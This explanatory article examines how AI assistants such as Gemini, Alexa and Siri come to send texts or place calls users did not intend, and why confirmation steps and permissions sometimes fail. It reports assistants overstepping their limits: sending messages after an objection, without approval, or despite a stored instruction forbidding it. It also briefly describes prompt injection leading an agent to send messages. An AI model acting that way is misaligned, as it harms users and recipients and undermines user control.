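# AI agents that send texts or place calls the user did not intend, and the confirmation steps meant to stop them

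## How an assistant sends a text or places a call

According to Asia Business Daily's *I Never Sent That*, a user in South Korea complained that Gemini, Google's AI assistant, had texted an acquaintance during a conversation about a made-up scenario. Google replied that the user may have selected "Yes" on a confirmation screen.

Gemini is one of a growing number of AI agents, which are AI systems that can take actions, such as sending a text, as well as answer questions. Consumer products built on them are usually called assistants. An assistant with access to a phone can text and call people in the owner's name, and its texts arrive from the owner's number like any other. Some of these messages and calls are unintended, meaning that the user did not want them at all, or wanted a different recipient, wording or time. To prevent this, makers rely mainly on a confirmation step, a request shown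 on the screen or spoken aloud just before a single action, which the user must accept for the action to go ahead. When something goes wrong, the maker often cites the user's approval as evidence that the user wanted the message. How strong that evidence is depends a good deal on what the software did in the seconds before the approval.

### From a sentence to a sent text

Suppose someone says to an assistant, "text Mina that I'm late".

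The language model inside the assistant receives that sentence as part of a context, which is all the text available to it at that moment. This usually includes the conversation so far, the maker's instructions, and a description of each available action. From this the model produces either an answer or a command to act. The request about Mina is clear, but it would be much less clear if the user had spent ten minutes asking for advice about her, or writing a story in which somebody is late, and then typed "I should tell her I'm running late". People use the same words to think aloud and to give orders, and a model that mistakes thinking aloud for an order will start on a message that nobody requested.

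Google's help page *Make calls with the Gemini mobile app on Android* includes sample conversations that move directly from discussion to a call. In one, the user asks for help negotiating the price of a car over the phone, then tells Gemini to call the dealership. In another, the user asks about nearby Thai restaurants, then for a summary of reviews, and then says "Ok, call this restaurant". This is convenient, and it works only because the model still has the earlier turns and can identify which restaurant "this" is. Those same turns can also lead the model to place a mistaken call.

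Next the model chooses a tool, which is a piece of ordinary software that the maker has put at its disposal, along with a plain-language note on what the software does. Such notes rarely reach the public. Mehta and AssembleDebug (2026), in *ChatGPT is eyeing Gemini’s job on Android, with ability to make calls*, published several that they had found in unreleased code for OpenAI's app. One informs the model that a music tool "does not open an app or choose new music". Another directs it to use the screen-reading tool afresh for every new question about the screen. For Mina, the model would pick a messaging tool and write a tool call, the structured command by which it asks other software to act. A simplified, invented one might look like this:

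`send_message(recipient: "Mina", text: "I'm running late", app: "Messages")`

The model fills in every field, and any of them can be wrong. The user supplied two words of content, and the model may turn them into "So sorry, I'll be 20 minutes late!", adding an apology and a number the user didn't provide. The choice of app is also a guess. By default, Gemini uses the app it last used to message the same contact, according to Google's *Send messages with the Gemini mobile app on Android*, so a user who expects an SMS may send another type of message.

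Then the software has to match "Mina" to a phone number. If the user knows two Minas, or a Mina and a Minna, it can pick the wrong recipient at this step. Google invites users to share their contacts and, for calls, their call logs, which it says help Gemini reach the right person. Gemini can also act on "call my sister" if the user has already saved that relationship. More data should make wrong matches rarer, but it doesn't help the user notice one, and neither does a confirmation step that displays only the first name.

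The assistant may then ask the user to confirm, using a button, a typed question or a spoken one. A button press is unambiguous to the software, although the user can press it by accident. Typed and spoken answers need interpretation, possibly by the same model that proposed the message. For example, the assistant might ask whether to send the text, and the user might reply, "OK, but is the 8:15 still running?" That "OK" might be an approval, or it might just be how the user starts sentences. If the software counts it as a yes, it sends the text even though the user meant the reply as a question.

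In the last step, the phone sends the message. Even a correct message to the correct Mina can go out at the wrong time, because the user wanted to check the trains first, or said "when I leave" and the model left out that condition. Nobody can recall an ordinary SMS once the network has delivered it.

A confirmation step protects against some of these errors better than others. It has a good chance of exposing a wrong recipient or a wrong text if it shows both in full and the user reads them. It is less effective when the user made no request, because the user isn't expecting the question and is thinking about something else. When the software misreads the user's reply, the confirmation step itself has failed, so asking again in the same way would add little.

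### Permission is not confirmation

Phones also show permission requests, which are easy to confuse with confirmations because both tend to appear as a small box with a yes button. A permission is access that the user grants in advance, usually once, such as letting an app send SMS or read contacts. It covers every later message, while a confirmation covers only one.

The ChatGPT code includes the permission request "Allow this workspace to place calls from your phone?", which covers calls in general. Another string reads "Let ChatGPT place phone calls from this phone when you ask." The words "when you ask" describe how OpenAI means the model to behave. Android does not enforce them, because its permission to place calls does not depend on whether anybody asked for a particular call. None of the strings that Mehta and AssembleDebug published is a request to approve one specific text or call.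 The code is unfinished and OpenAI may never release the feature, so the strings are weak evidence about the eventual product.

Confirmations also differ in how they are enforced. In some designs, software outside the model blocks the tool call until the user taps to confirm, and nothing the model writes can bypass that block. In others, the developer instructs the model to ask before sending, but the tool will send whenever the model calls it. This protection works only while the model follows the instruction, which it cannot do once the instruction is no longer in its context. Users cannot easily tell these designs apart, because a chat message asking "Shall I send this?" looks the same in both.

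On an iPhone, the software requires the user to confirm a text that an app has drafted. Apple's *MFMessageComposeViewController* documents the standard window through which an app can offer to send a text. The app fills in the recipients and the words, then presents the window. The user can edit, send or cancel the message, and if they choose to send it, Apple's own Messages app does the sending. Apple forbids developers to modify the structure of the window. An assistant that is an ordinary iPhone app can therefore draft the text to Mina, but the user has to press Send. Ordinary phone calls work similarly. When an app tries to place one, recent versions of iOS show the number and wait for a tap before the call goes out.

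Android leaves more to the developer. Xamarin's *Send an SMS*, a guide for programmers, explains that an app can open the phone's SMS app with the number and message filled in, or obtain the SMS permission and send the text in the background. For calls, a tutorial from Android Authority, a news site about Android, similarly describes one command that loads a number into the dialler, where the user must confirm the call, and another that dials automatically. Only the second command needs a special permission. So on Android, the permission in effect lets an app skip the system's confirmation. Once the user has granted it, the assistant asks for confirmation only if its maker has built in that step.

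Requiring the user to confirm every text suits some apps better than others. In *Limits to Apple Messaging*, a question on Apple's developer site, a programmer describes an app that texts the user's location to a third party in case the user goes missing. The programmer has learned from an AI coding tool that on the iPhone the user must press Send for every message. The Android version apparently needs only a permission granted ahead of time. An injured person may be unable to press anything, so the iPhone's requirement defeats the purpose of this app. The requirement is much less of a problem for an assistant in the middle of a chat, because the user is normally there with the phone in hand, though it might still be a problem for someone who is driving.

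### Agents that operate the screen

A model can send a message by making a tool call or by using apps as a person does, reading the screen and tapping. To text Mina the second way, a screen-operating agent would open a messaging app, find her thread, type the words and press the send button. It could make all the errors above as well as new ones, such as tapping the thread above hers. Confirmation is also harder to enforce. A program can intercept a tool call and show the user its labelled recipient and text, but a tap is only a position on a screen, so something must first recognise that it will send the message.

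In February 2026, Google announced a feature of this kind for Gemini, called screen automation. Google promised in *Let Gemini handle your multi-step daily tasks on Android* (2026) that automations "begin with your command" and stop when the task is finished. The feature is in beta on a few Pixel and Samsung phones in the United States and Korea, and is mainly for ordering rides, restaurant food and groceries. Gemini works in a virtual phone environment on the device while the user does other things, and the user can check its progress, stop the task or take over.

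Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps* describes both a permission and a confirmation step. The permission controls whether Gemini may read and operate other apps' screens, and users can set it to "Always allow", "Ask every time" or "Do not allow". Separately, Gemini "aims to ask" for the user's review before certain actions, such as sending a message to a driver. That wording is not a guarantee, and Google warns that Gemini may tap the wrong button or buy something without permission. It also warns of prompt injection, in which text hidden in a website, an email or an app makes the agent do something the user never asked for, such as send messages through an app's chat. Google tells users that watching the task is their most important protection and that they are responsible for what Gemini does, including its mistakes.

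Google's sales copy is more confident than a help page that lists unauthorised purchases among the things that can go wrong. In *Task Assistance with Gemini*, Google tells customers that they can "tap to confirm" and remain in "complete control of every action", a claim that is hard to reconcile with that warning.

Gemini would probably not use screen automation to send the text to Mina. It uses a Connected App, Google's term for an app or service that Gemini can reach directly, whenever one can do the job, and screen automation does not work on apps that are available as Connected Apps. Messages, Phone and WhatsApp are all Connected Apps. Google's assurance about reviewing messages before they are sent therefore applies to screen automation, which ordinary texts do not use.

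### What Google documents about Gemini's texts and calls

Gemini can send texts through the Messages connection only if the user gives the Google app access to SMS. Access to contacts is optional. The connection otherwise works automatically, subject to the phone's permissions and other settings, and users can disconnect it at any time. People who moved to Gemini from the older Google Assistant with the Personal Results setting turned off may have to connect it themselves. Google's help page for WhatsApp described the same arrangement in late November 2026. Many people will therefore have an assistant that can text, even though they never made a separate decision to allow it.

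Gemini can also text and call when the user has turned off activity saving. The setting was called Gemini Apps Activity in 2025 and has since appeared in Google's help pages as Keep Activity and, more recently, History. Until July 2025, the phone and messaging features worked only with it on. Google's announcement of the change alarmed some users, who could not tell whether Gemini would still access their apps after they had opted out. Google told Android Authority (2025) that the update was "good for users" because they could now send messages and start calls with the setting off. 9to5Google explained at the time that the setting determines whether a user's prompts appear in an activity log. Even with it off, Google keeps conversations for up to 72 hours.

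A text that Gemini sends by mistake may stay on the recipient's phone for years. If there is a dispute over whether the user asked for it, the best evidence is the conversation that led to it, but a user who has turned saving off may find no log of that conversation.

Gemini can also place calls and send messages from a locked phone if the user turns on a setting that allows it, according to Google's *How your Gemini mobile app can help when your phone is locked*. This setting is a permission in the sense above because the user turns it on once and it applies to every later request at the lock screen.

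According to Google, the Messages connection cannot create or message group chats, add audio or video, or read and summarise the user's existing messages. It is also unavailable in Live chats, Gemini's mode for continuous spoken conversation. The group chat restriction somewhat limits the damage from a stray text, because the text does not go to a whole family or office at once. But because the connection cannot read existing messages, Gemini cannot use it to check earlier threads and work out which Mina the user means.

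A separate feature, with its own access settings, lets the assistant read and reply to incoming messages through the phone's notifications. On a locked phone, this feature requires two settings to be on, one that allows calls and messages without unlocking and another for sensitive notifications, according to Google's *Control your Android mobile device & apps with Utilities*.

To place a call, Gemini needs the Phone permission and uses the device's own calling app. It dials and the user talks, unlike newer agents that hold the conversation themselves. Google tells people not to use Gemini for emergency calls, though its sample requests include "Can you call the nearest hospital".

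The help pages for texts, calls and WhatsApp do not mention confirmation. Google's sample conversation about texting ends after the user asks for a congratulations message, has it rewritten as a haiku, and types "Send it to [contact name]". It does not mention a screen that shows the message and waits for approval. Google referred to such a screen in the South Korean dispute, but users cannot learn from these pages when it appears, what it displays, whether a typed reply counts as a yes, or whether software or the model is responsible for showing it. Outsiders therefore cannot use these pages to check Google's answer when it responds to a complaint by pointing to an approval.

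### Which other assistants can text

When a user tells Siri, Apple's assistant, whom to text and dictates the message, Siri shows the message and asks whether to send it. The user then says "Yes" or "Send", or else "No" or "Cancel" (Sellers, 2026). Siri is part of the operating system, so the tap that Apple requires in other companies' apps does not apply to it.

Users can also turn off the confirmation step. Rees (2026), in *Send Text Messages via Siri Automatically without Confirmation*, explains how to do this in iOS 27 with a switch named "Automatically Send Messages". Other switches cover headphones, cars and home devices. Rees presents the change as a time-saver for people who find the extra question annoying, but warns about sending things by accident. A user who makes the change gives standing permission instead of confirming each message, and that permission will be the only approval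 on record if Siri mishears a name six months later.

OpenClaw and Meta's Muse can also send messages in a user's name. As of late November 2026, ChatGPT cannot do so as an Android phone's default assistant; in that role it can only hold voice conversations and give written answers. The code that Mehta and AssembleDebug examined suggests that calls, texts, contacts and call history will be added later, all subject to the user's permission. It also contains a setting named `allowedWhileLocked`, which may mean that users could summon Dots, OpenAI's always-on agents, from a locked phone. It is not yet known whether a finished version would ask before sending each text.

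## Alexa in 2018: background talk taken for a yes

Voice assistants could send messages for their users years before companies built them on large language models. In May 2018, a woman in Portland, Oregon, told the Seattle television station KIRO 7 that Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, had recorded a private conversation in her home and sent it to someone in the family's contact list. The station identified her only as Danielle. Her family had Amazon devices in every room to control the heat, the lights and the security system.

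The recipient was one of her husband's employees, 176 miles away in Seattle. He phoned and told the couple to unplug their Alexa devices because someone was hacking them. Her husband didn't believe the employee until he described hearing the couple talk about hardwood floors.

There was no hacker. Amazon confirmed that an Echo, its smart speaker, had sent the recording by mistake.

### Amazon's account

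An Echo listens continuously for a wake word, normally "Alexa", and starts streaming sound to Amazon's servers when it detects one. Amazon told KIRO 7 that the family's Echo woke because a word in the background conversation sounded like "Alexa". The software interpreted what the couple said next as a request to send a message. Alexa asked aloud, "To whom?", and the software interpreted more of the conversation as a contact's name. Alexa then said that name and asked whether it was right, and the software interpreted more conversation as "right".

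That makes four errors, and the statement probably left out a fifth. Amazon (2018) explained in a letter to two US senators that July that a more powerful program in the cloud checks the audio again for the wake word and cuts off the stream if it cannot confirm the word. The Portland stream stayed open, so this program must have accepted the wrong word too.

Even a genuine "right" would have approved only the recipient, because the question didn't cover the message. According to an undated guide from Pocket-lint, a technology site, Alexa usually sends a text by confirming the recipient, asking for the message, and then sending it. If the Echo followed the same order in Portland, the remarks about floors came after its last question, so nobody had a chance to approve them.

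Danielle said that the device gave no audible warning that it was about to send anything, whereas Amazon said that Alexa had spoken twice. Both accounts could be true if the couple were out of earshot. Moren (2018), in *The story behind the Echo eavesdropping story*, suspected that Alexa's question came from a device in another room, or from one with the volume turned down. Moren had two Echos in a small apartment and found that the wrong one often answered. This would have many chances to happen in a home with a device in every room. An Echo can also pick up speech from across a room or through a doorway when its volume is too low for the people speaking to hear it. Amazon's statement doesn't give the Echo's location or volume, so Moren's explanation remains a guess.

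Amazon did not argue that the family had approved the message, although its software had registered a yes. According to Danielle, an engineer told her that the logs matched her story and apologised about 15 times in half an hour. Amazon kept the audio of requests until customers deleted it, which is probably how it could tell that the approval was false. If it had logged only the software's interpretation, the record would have shown a request, a name and a "right", as it would for an intended message.

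### How often speakers wake by mistake

False wakes happen often enough to measure in a laboratory. For *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?* (2020), Schönherr, Golla and colleagues put 11 smart speakers about a metre from a loudspeaker in a soundproof chamber and played them 24-hour samples of television, news and recorded speech, twice each. Light sensors registered when a speaker lit up. The researchers replayed every apparent false wake ten times, and two reviewers checked that nobody had said the wake word or something closely related, such as "Alexander".

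In 13 English-language samples totaling 312 hours of audio, researchers found about 100 places that woke an Echo set to "Alexa", or roughly one every three hours. The triggers included the phrase "a lesson" and a car horn in *The Simpsons*. On the same material, Apple's HomePod had fewer than ten false wakes, and a speaker running Microsoft's Cortana had nearly 200.

False wakes are partly a design choice. Schönherr and colleagues examined the software of a first-generation Echo and found that it scored each possible wake word from 0 to 1 and woke the speaker above 0.57. Raising that threshold would reduce false wakes, but the speaker would fail to respond to its owner more often.

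For *When Speakers Are All Ears*, Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (2020) played 134 hours of Netflix shows to smart speakers, twice in the United States in November 2019 and twice in Britain in January 2020. The highest rate in the American tests was 0.95 false wakes an hour, from an Echo Dot set to the wake word "Echo" during *Riverdale*. With "Alexa" as the wake word, no show produced more than 0.38 an hour. The typical false wake lasted a few seconds, too short for an exchange like the one in Portland. When the same audio was repeated, it usually woke the speaker less than a quarter of the time.

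Television is an imperfect substitute for a family talking at home, and the devices tested are from several years ago. Neither experiment measured how often a false wake leads to a message. Still, the results suggest that the first error in Portland was ordinary, unlike the events that followed.

### Why the last question failed with the rest

In Portland, the approval came through the same microphone and speech recognition as the supposed request. Whatever made the software mishear the couple the first time, such as distance, noise or their not talking to it, was still there a few seconds later. If they did not hear the question, they had no reason to say no. They kept talking, and people often say "right" when they agree with each other.

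The wake-word checks provide some direct evidence that such errors are correlated. Very little ordinary speech sounds like "Alexa", so if the cloud program's mistakes were independent of those made by the program on the speaker, the cloud program should reject nearly every false wake. Schönherr and colleagues estimated, from how long the speakers stayed lit, that the cloud programs accepted about half of the false wakes, though the share varied by wake word. A sound that one program mistakes for the wake word is much more likely than a random sound to fool another.

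Still, a second check on the same audio can be useful. Microsoft's cloud program accepted only 8 of Cortana's 197 false wakes. But such a program works without anyone's attention, whereas a spoken question protects people only if they hear it.

The difference that this makes is easiest to see with numbers. The ones below are invented. Suppose that 10 million speakers each have one false wake a day that gets past both wake-word checks. The chance that such a wake ends in an unintended message is

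P(request) × P(name | request) × P(yes | request and name)

where each term is the probability that the software mishears background talk in that way, and the vertical bar means "given that the earlier error has happened". If the errors are independent, the earlier ones make no difference to the later ones. An engineer might then take the figures for names and approvals from tests with people who are listening to Alexa and answering its questions. If the errors are dependent, those figures are far too low for people who don't know that Alexa has asked them anything.

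| Invented figures | Independent errors | One error makes the next likely |
|---|---|---|
| Talk misheard as a request to send a message | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Talk then misheard as a contact's name | 1 in 100 | 1 in 5 |
| Talk then misheard as "right" | 1 in 100 | 1 in 2 |
| All three, per false wake | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 10 million |
| Unintended messages from 10 million speakers | About one every three years | About one a day |

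The final question stops 99 of every 100 mistaken messages that reach it if the errors are independent, but only half if they are dependent. Asking "Are you sure?" aloud after that might stop half of the rest. Requiring a tap on a phone would work better, because background talk can't trigger it. A typed reply would also work better, unless the software misread it.

Amazon said in 2019 that it had sold more than 100 million devices with Alexa. Across that many devices, the invented figures would mean about four unintended messages a year if the errors were independent, and about ten a day if they were not.

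How often this happens is unknown. Amazon told the senators that it knew of fewer than ten complaints about Alexa misinterpreting a conversation as a request to send a message, and that customers talked to Alexa billions of times a month. Complaints probably undercount the problem, since a person who never heard Alexa's question may learn of the message only if the recipient mentions it. The Portland case was also not the first reported. According to KPBS's *Amazon Echo Recorded And Sent Couple's Conversation*, a man in North Carolina said in 2017 that his Echo had sent 20 seconds of his conversation to his insurance agent. Still, Amazon's description of these events as very rare seems fair. Moren agreed, adding that with so many devices in use, even a one-in-a-million event will happen sometimes.

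I am more sceptical of the reason Amazon gave. In its letter, Amazon attributes the rarity to Alexa confirming important actions, then describes a case in which the confirmation failed. Such messages could be rare even if the confirmation did almost nothing, because background talk seldom resembles a request to send a message. In both columns of the table, such messages are rare mostly because that first error is rare.

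### What Amazon changed

Amazon said in May 2018 that it was "evaluating options" to make a repeat less likely. In its letter to the senators two months later, it promised continued work on wake-word accuracy and false responses but announced no change to the confirmation step. Moren had suggested that an Echo could ask its confirmation questions at an audible volume even when its owner had turned the sound down.

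Alexa's calling and messaging have become easier to turn off. In 2018, customers had to contact Amazon to do it, unless the device was in a parental-control mode. Amazon offered to turn them off for Danielle so that she could keep using her smart-home controls, but she wanted a refund. Amazon's help page *Alexa Calling and Messaging* now has instructions for turning off communications on specific devices. Doing so blocks intended messages from those devices as well as unintended ones.

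The wake word check works much as it did in 2018. Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs* describes the same two stages, in which the device checks the audio and the cloud then checks the same audio.

The process for sending messages now depends on the message type and the device. With Alexa+, the newer version of the assistant, users must enable texting and pair their phone with the Echo before they can text their contacts, according to Amazon's *Bluetooth Set Up for Text to Contacts with Alexa+*. This setup gives Alexa permission to send texts but doesn't confirm each one. For email, Amazon's *Using Email to Contacts with Alexa+* tells users to say the contact's name and the message, then "review the draft and confirm to send". This improves on the Portland question because it covers the words as well as the recipient. The page doesn't specify whether users confirm by touch or by voice,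 and if they confirm by voice, Alexa could still mistake background talk for a yes.

Sending a text through Alexa in a car is a "voice-only experience", according to Amazon's developer documentation, so any confirmation has to come through the same microphone as the request, possibly while passengers are talking.

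## Gemini in South Korea: a text sent in the middle of a hypothetical conversation

The South Korean user who complained about Gemini in January 2026 knew about Gemini's question and objected, but by the user's account Gemini sent the text anyway. In the Portland case, the couple apparently didn't know that Alexa had asked them anything.

The user posted the story on social media, and Asia Business Daily reported it on January 29 without naming them. The user had been talking with Gemini about an imaginary illegal entry into China, and Gemini had written a "declaration of illegal entry". Then, according to the user, Gemini said it would send the declaration and asked for confirmation. The startled user replied, "Why would you send that?" and Gemini immediately sent it, in the early morning, to an acquaintance the user didn't know especially well.

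*Gemini Reliability Crisis*, a blog post by the pseudonymous Editor J, adds that Gemini addressed the declaration to Xi Jinping, China's president, and that the declaration mentioned arriving in a small boat and carried the user's signature. According to Editor J, the text went to a colleague at 5 a.m. The post credits these details only to "reports in Korea", so they may be wrong. If they are right, the content, recipient and hour make it hard to believe that the user meant to send the text.

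Everything known about the conversation comes from the user. Asia Business Daily's article includes no screenshot of it, and nobody appears to have published a log. But I'm less inclined to think the user invented the story because it includes a request for confirmation. That detail helps Google, so someone making up a story about an out-of-control AI would have little reason to add it.

### Google's reply

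Google replied that the user may have selected "Yes" on the confirmation screen. In Editor J's fuller account of the reply, Google Korea suggested that the user may have answered "yes" when Gemini asked or tapped a "send" button, and stressed that Gemini does not send messages without the user's prior consent.

If only a button press counts as confirmation, no reply that the user typed could have sent the text. If a typed reply also counts, the software has to determine which replies mean yes, and it could mistake "Why would you send that?" for a yes.

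Both versions also include the words "may have". In the Portland case, an Amazon engineer reportedly told the customer that the logs matched her story. Google seems instead to have inferred what the user did from how Gemini should work. This assumes that the confirmation step worked, which is the point in dispute. But Google may not have had a better option. The complaint began as a social media post, so Google may not have known whose account to check, and it may no longer have had the conversation if the user had turned activity saving off.

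"Prior consent" is also ambiguous. It could mean approval of the specific text or the SMS permission that every user of the feature has granted. In the second sense, Google's assurance would be true of every text Gemini sends, including those sent by mistake.

Asia Business Daily describes one other check, in which the system confirms its connection to Google Assistant before sending a message to a contact. That check can establish that Gemini is able to send a text, but not whether the user wants to send one.

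### Four explanations

The simplest explanation is that the user tapped the confirmation button by mistake. It may have appeared as the user was reaching for the keyboard, or the user may have pressed it out of habit before realizing what it was for. The objection would then have come too late. People are not good at recalling the order of two events a second apart, especially at that hour, so an honest user could remember objecting first.

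A second possibility is that Gemini mistook the objection for approval. Asia Business Daily doesn't specify whether the user typed or spoke the reply, and its English wording is presumably a translation. In casual Korean, one way to ask "Why would you send that?" is *geugeol wae bonae?* Without *wae* ("why"), the same sentence can mean "Send that." If the user spoke, speech recognition could have turned the objection into a command by missing that one syllable. This is a guess, since the user's Korean wording isn't public. A current language model should rarely misread a typed question, but software that treats any reply other than "no" or "cancel" as permission would still send the text.

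There may also have been no confirmation step, even though Gemini asked a question. If the question was only chat text and no software held the message back, the model might have made the tool call without waiting for an answer, or made it on the next turn regardless of the reply. To the user, this would look the same as Gemini ignoring a real confirmation step.

Finally, the user's account may be incomplete. The user may have told Gemini to send the declaration as part of the imagined scenario, then forgotten or left out that line, not necessarily dishonestly. Such an instruction would also help explain the oddest part of the story, the choice of recipient. Neither report explains how Gemini came to text an acquaintance whom the user hardly knew. Perhaps the user had mentioned this person earlier in the conversation. Or perhaps, if Editor J is right about the addressee, Gemini searched the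 contacts for "Xi Jinping" and picked a name that looked or sounded similar. The acquaintance's name as saved in the phone would be a useful clue.

The four explanations make different predictions about what happened just before the text went out.

| Explanation | What caused the text to go out | Order of events |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken tap | A tap on "Yes" or "Send" | Question, tap, text; the objection may come after the tap |
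| Objection taken for approval | The user's reply | Question, objection, text; no tap |
| No working confirmation step | The model's tool call alone | The text may go out before Gemini has received the objection |
| Incomplete account | An instruction or a "yes" that the user left out | Instruction or "yes", then text |

The best evidence would be a Google record of the tool call showing the recipient, the message, the time, and the event that allowed it to proceed, but Google has not said publicly whether it keeps one. The next best would be a full transcript, which would show whether the user had named the acquaintance or told Gemini to send anything, though it might not show taps. A screenshot of the last few lines would be less useful because it would omit the start of the conversation, but it could show whether the question came with a button.

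The recipient's phone shows when the text arrived. If that was clearly before the time of the objection in the transcript, the objection can't have triggered the text. A later arrival wouldn't prove that it did, since mobile networks sometimes deliver texts late.

Another approach would be to give Gemini the same conversation and the same objection a hundred times and count how often it sends the text. If it sent the text even once, that would show the second explanation is possible, but a hundred trials without a text would be less informative because Google keeps replacing its models. Editor J reports that on March 3, 2026, Google gave six days' notice before shutting down the stable Gemini 3 Pro and moving developers to version 3.1. The user's evidence may also be gone, since many Gemini users reported in late February that they had lost months of conversation history, which Google's engineers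 traced to a background process that had corrupted the data.

The user and Google agree that Gemini asked before sending the text, and disagree only about the user's answer. If the user's account is right, Gemini may have misread the reply, or its question may not have controlled whether the text was sent. Google's account is consistent with the user tapping to confirm. There is not enough public evidence to tell which account is correct.

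### How a story turns into a text

Even in Google's short sample conversation about a congratulations message, the meaning of "it" changes. In "Actually, make it a haiku", "it" means the original message. In "Send it to [contact name]", "it" means the haiku, because Gemini has to treat the latest version as the one to send. If Gemini had offered three haikus, "it" could have meant any of them. Gemini also has to send only the poem, without any surrounding text meant for the user, such as "Here's a haiku for the happy couple!"

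Google's examples with pictures require Gemini to do more. In one, Gemini has generated a colouring-book image of a knight fighting a giant cat, and the user types, "Send it to my wife and ask her to print it." Gemini must find the wife's contact details, attach the picture and write a request that the user has only described.

These examples are easy because the user wants to send something from the start, or at least says so plainly at the end. Fiction is harder because a character may send a message that the user does not want sent. Suppose a user is writing a short story about a nurse who discovers that her manager, Mr Park, is stealing medicine. The user asks Gemini for the nurse's resignation letter and then for an angrier version. After Gemini writes both, the user types, "Good. She sends it to Mr Park that night."

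The user means that sentence as part of the story, but it contains a verb, a recipient, and an "it" that refers to a finished letter, which is nearly everything a messaging tool needs. Park is also one of the most common surnames in Korea, and the user's landlord is a Mr Park. Gemini asks, "Shall I send it to Mr Park?" The user takes this for a question about the plot and types, "Yes, and he reads it on the train home," so the landlord receives a letter accusing him of stealing medicine.

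In this invented example, the user read the question and deliberately answered "yes", but was talking about a character. Nobody pressed the wrong button, and the software did not mishear anything, unlike Alexa in Portland. The log would contain a question, an approval and a text, so if the user complained, the maker could truthfully reply that the user had said yes.

If the user really were a nurse, Mr Park really were her manager, and she had asked for help with her resignation, the same "Shall I send it to Mr Park?" and the same "yes" would be a proper request and approval. A reader can tell what the user agreed to only from the earlier lines, so a maker that quotes the approval alone has left out much of the evidence.

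The model still has those earlier lines in its context if the conversation fits. But the line that set up the story may be thousands of words back, while the recent ones read like a draft of a letter. People also rarely say that a story is over. They ask a practical question, go back to the plot, and then ask for advice about a real person who resembles one of the characters. The model has to infer each change from the wording.

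A maker could reduce this risk by blocking the messaging tool until the user gives a direct order that names a contact. If the account is complete, that rule would probably have stopped the Korean user's text. It would also make the assistant less convenient, and Google advertises that convenience. On its help page, Google invites people to ask for a message "in any way that feels natural and conversational". According to Asia Business Daily's *Video Production Showcasing Google Gemini Usage* (2025), Google Korea gave an example at a workshop in Seoul. A user could remark that a meeting with CEO Hong Gildong (a stock name in Korea, like John Smith) looked impossible this week, then add, "Ask if next Tuesday at 12:30 p.m. works." Google Korea said Gemini would open the messaging app, carry out the request and save the meeting to the calendar.

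The command in that example has no recipient, so Gemini has to take one from the previous remark, as most users would want. Taking a recipient from a passing remark in the same way could hurt someone who is only making up a story.

A clearer confirmation question would help, and users could still speak naturally. "Shall I send it to Mr Park?" could be about the story or the landlord. A box outside the conversation, showing the landlord's full name, his phone number and the whole letter above a button marked "Send text", would be hard to mistake for part of the story. The user could still tap the button by accident or without reading the box.

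### How much a "yes" would prove

If Google had a record of the Korean user tapping "Yes", it would settle how the text was sent, but it would be much weaker evidence that the user wanted to send it. Approval is good evidence of intent only when far more of the people who approve a message want it sent than don't. That depends partly on what led the assistant to propose the message.

In an example with invented numbers, an assistant proposes 10,000 texts, each after a direct request such as "text Mina that I'm late". In 9,500 cases the text is what the user wanted, and the user approves it. The other 500 texts contain a mistake, such as the wrong recipient, and the user approves 2% of those by accident or without looking. So 10 of the 9,510 approvals are mistaken, and about 99.9% are for texts the user wanted.

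Suppose the assistant proposes a text to 10,000 users in the middle of a made-up scenario. Only 10 of them want to send a text, and all 10 approve. Of the other 9,990, 2% approve it anyway, which is about 200 people. Fewer than 5% of the approvals are then for texts that the user wanted.

The confirmation step stops 98% of unwanted texts in both cases, but the assistant proposes texts nobody asked for at different rates. Nobody outside Google knows the real rates, and they may be very different from these. But the Korean case looks much more like the second group than the first, at least if the user never mentioned sending anything. A "yes" from that user should count as weaker evidence that they want to send a text than a "yes" from someone who had just dictated one to Mina.

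Complaints are imperfect evidence too, because people sometimes blame software for things they did themselves. Asia Business Daily's *"AI Did It"... But It Was a Lie After All* describes a man in Busan whom prosecutors charged with sending a victim 103 emails in 2023, including screenshots of sexual videos. His lawyer blamed a malfunctioning AI program on his phone. Neither the man nor his lawyer could show what the program had done or how, and in February 2025 a judge fined him 5 million won.

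A malfunction that sends 103 emails to one victim is much harder to believe than one that sends a single stray text during a conversation about something else. But an honest user would have trouble meeting the same demand for proof, because apart from the chat itself, Google probably holds the records that could show what Gemini did.

### Similar complaints

After the story spread, other Android users in South Korea described similar experiences. One claimed that Gemini "suddenly went out of control" during a conversation and tried to call the National Human Rights Commission, a state body that takes complaints about human rights violations. Another had asked Gemini for advice about a crush, and it tried to message that person.

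In both of these accounts, Gemini tried to act but was stopped. Asia Business Daily does not explain how, but most likely a confirmation step worked or the user cancelled in time. If so, the complaints are weak evidence that the confirmation step works, and they suggest that Gemini proposes actions too readily. The request about the crush could easily lead to this mistake, because advice about what to tell someone often includes a draft message that is ready to send.

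Workalizer's *Critical Gemini AI Error* retells a more serious claim from a thread on Google's support forum. Workalizer sells monitoring tools for Google Workspace, Google's office software, so it has a commercial interest in alarming readers. In its version, a user was drafting a sensitive message about a medical situation when Gemini skipped the confirmation prompt and texted the unfinished draft to the user's manager. The user tried to undo or delete the message and failed.

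This user had reportedly also used Saved Info, a feature for telling Gemini things to remember, to forbid it to send messages. But Saved Info probably just adds text to the model's input, and the model can fail to follow it. A volunteer expert on the forum, who posts as Fred SR, recommended denying the Google app access to SMS and contacts in Android's settings. Android itself enforces the SMS setting, so Gemini can't override it, but the user also loses the texts that Gemini would have sent correctly.

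Workalizer also supplies a complaint, titled "Critical Confirmation Bypass", for users to paste into Gemini's feedback form. It states that Gemini sent the text without showing the final dialog. This helps users who saw that happen, but someone who tapped "Send" by accident might paste the same words, and Google would then receive identical reports of different faults. The form's option to include system logs is more useful than the prepared text because the logs might show which fault occurred.

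Workalizer's *Gemini Sent an Email Without Permission?* describes the closest match to the Korean case. A user asks Gemini to "draft me an email to send to this website". Gemini prepares a draft, the user replies, "Just give it to me in copy paste format," and Gemini sends the email. The user was asking Gemini to hand over the text so they could send it themselves. But the first request contained the word "send", and Gemini may have had a finished email waiting for approval. If the account is accurate, Gemini treated a reply that was not a yes as approval, which is also what the Korean user described.

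All of these are users' own accounts, and the two from the support forum come through a vendor. The accounts can't be used to estimate how often Gemini sends unintended texts, because nobody has published how many it sends as intended. The South Korean complaints are also not fully independent of one another, since people who read about one incident are more likely to notice and post about similar ones. Still, the complaints make it less likely that the first user's experience was unique.

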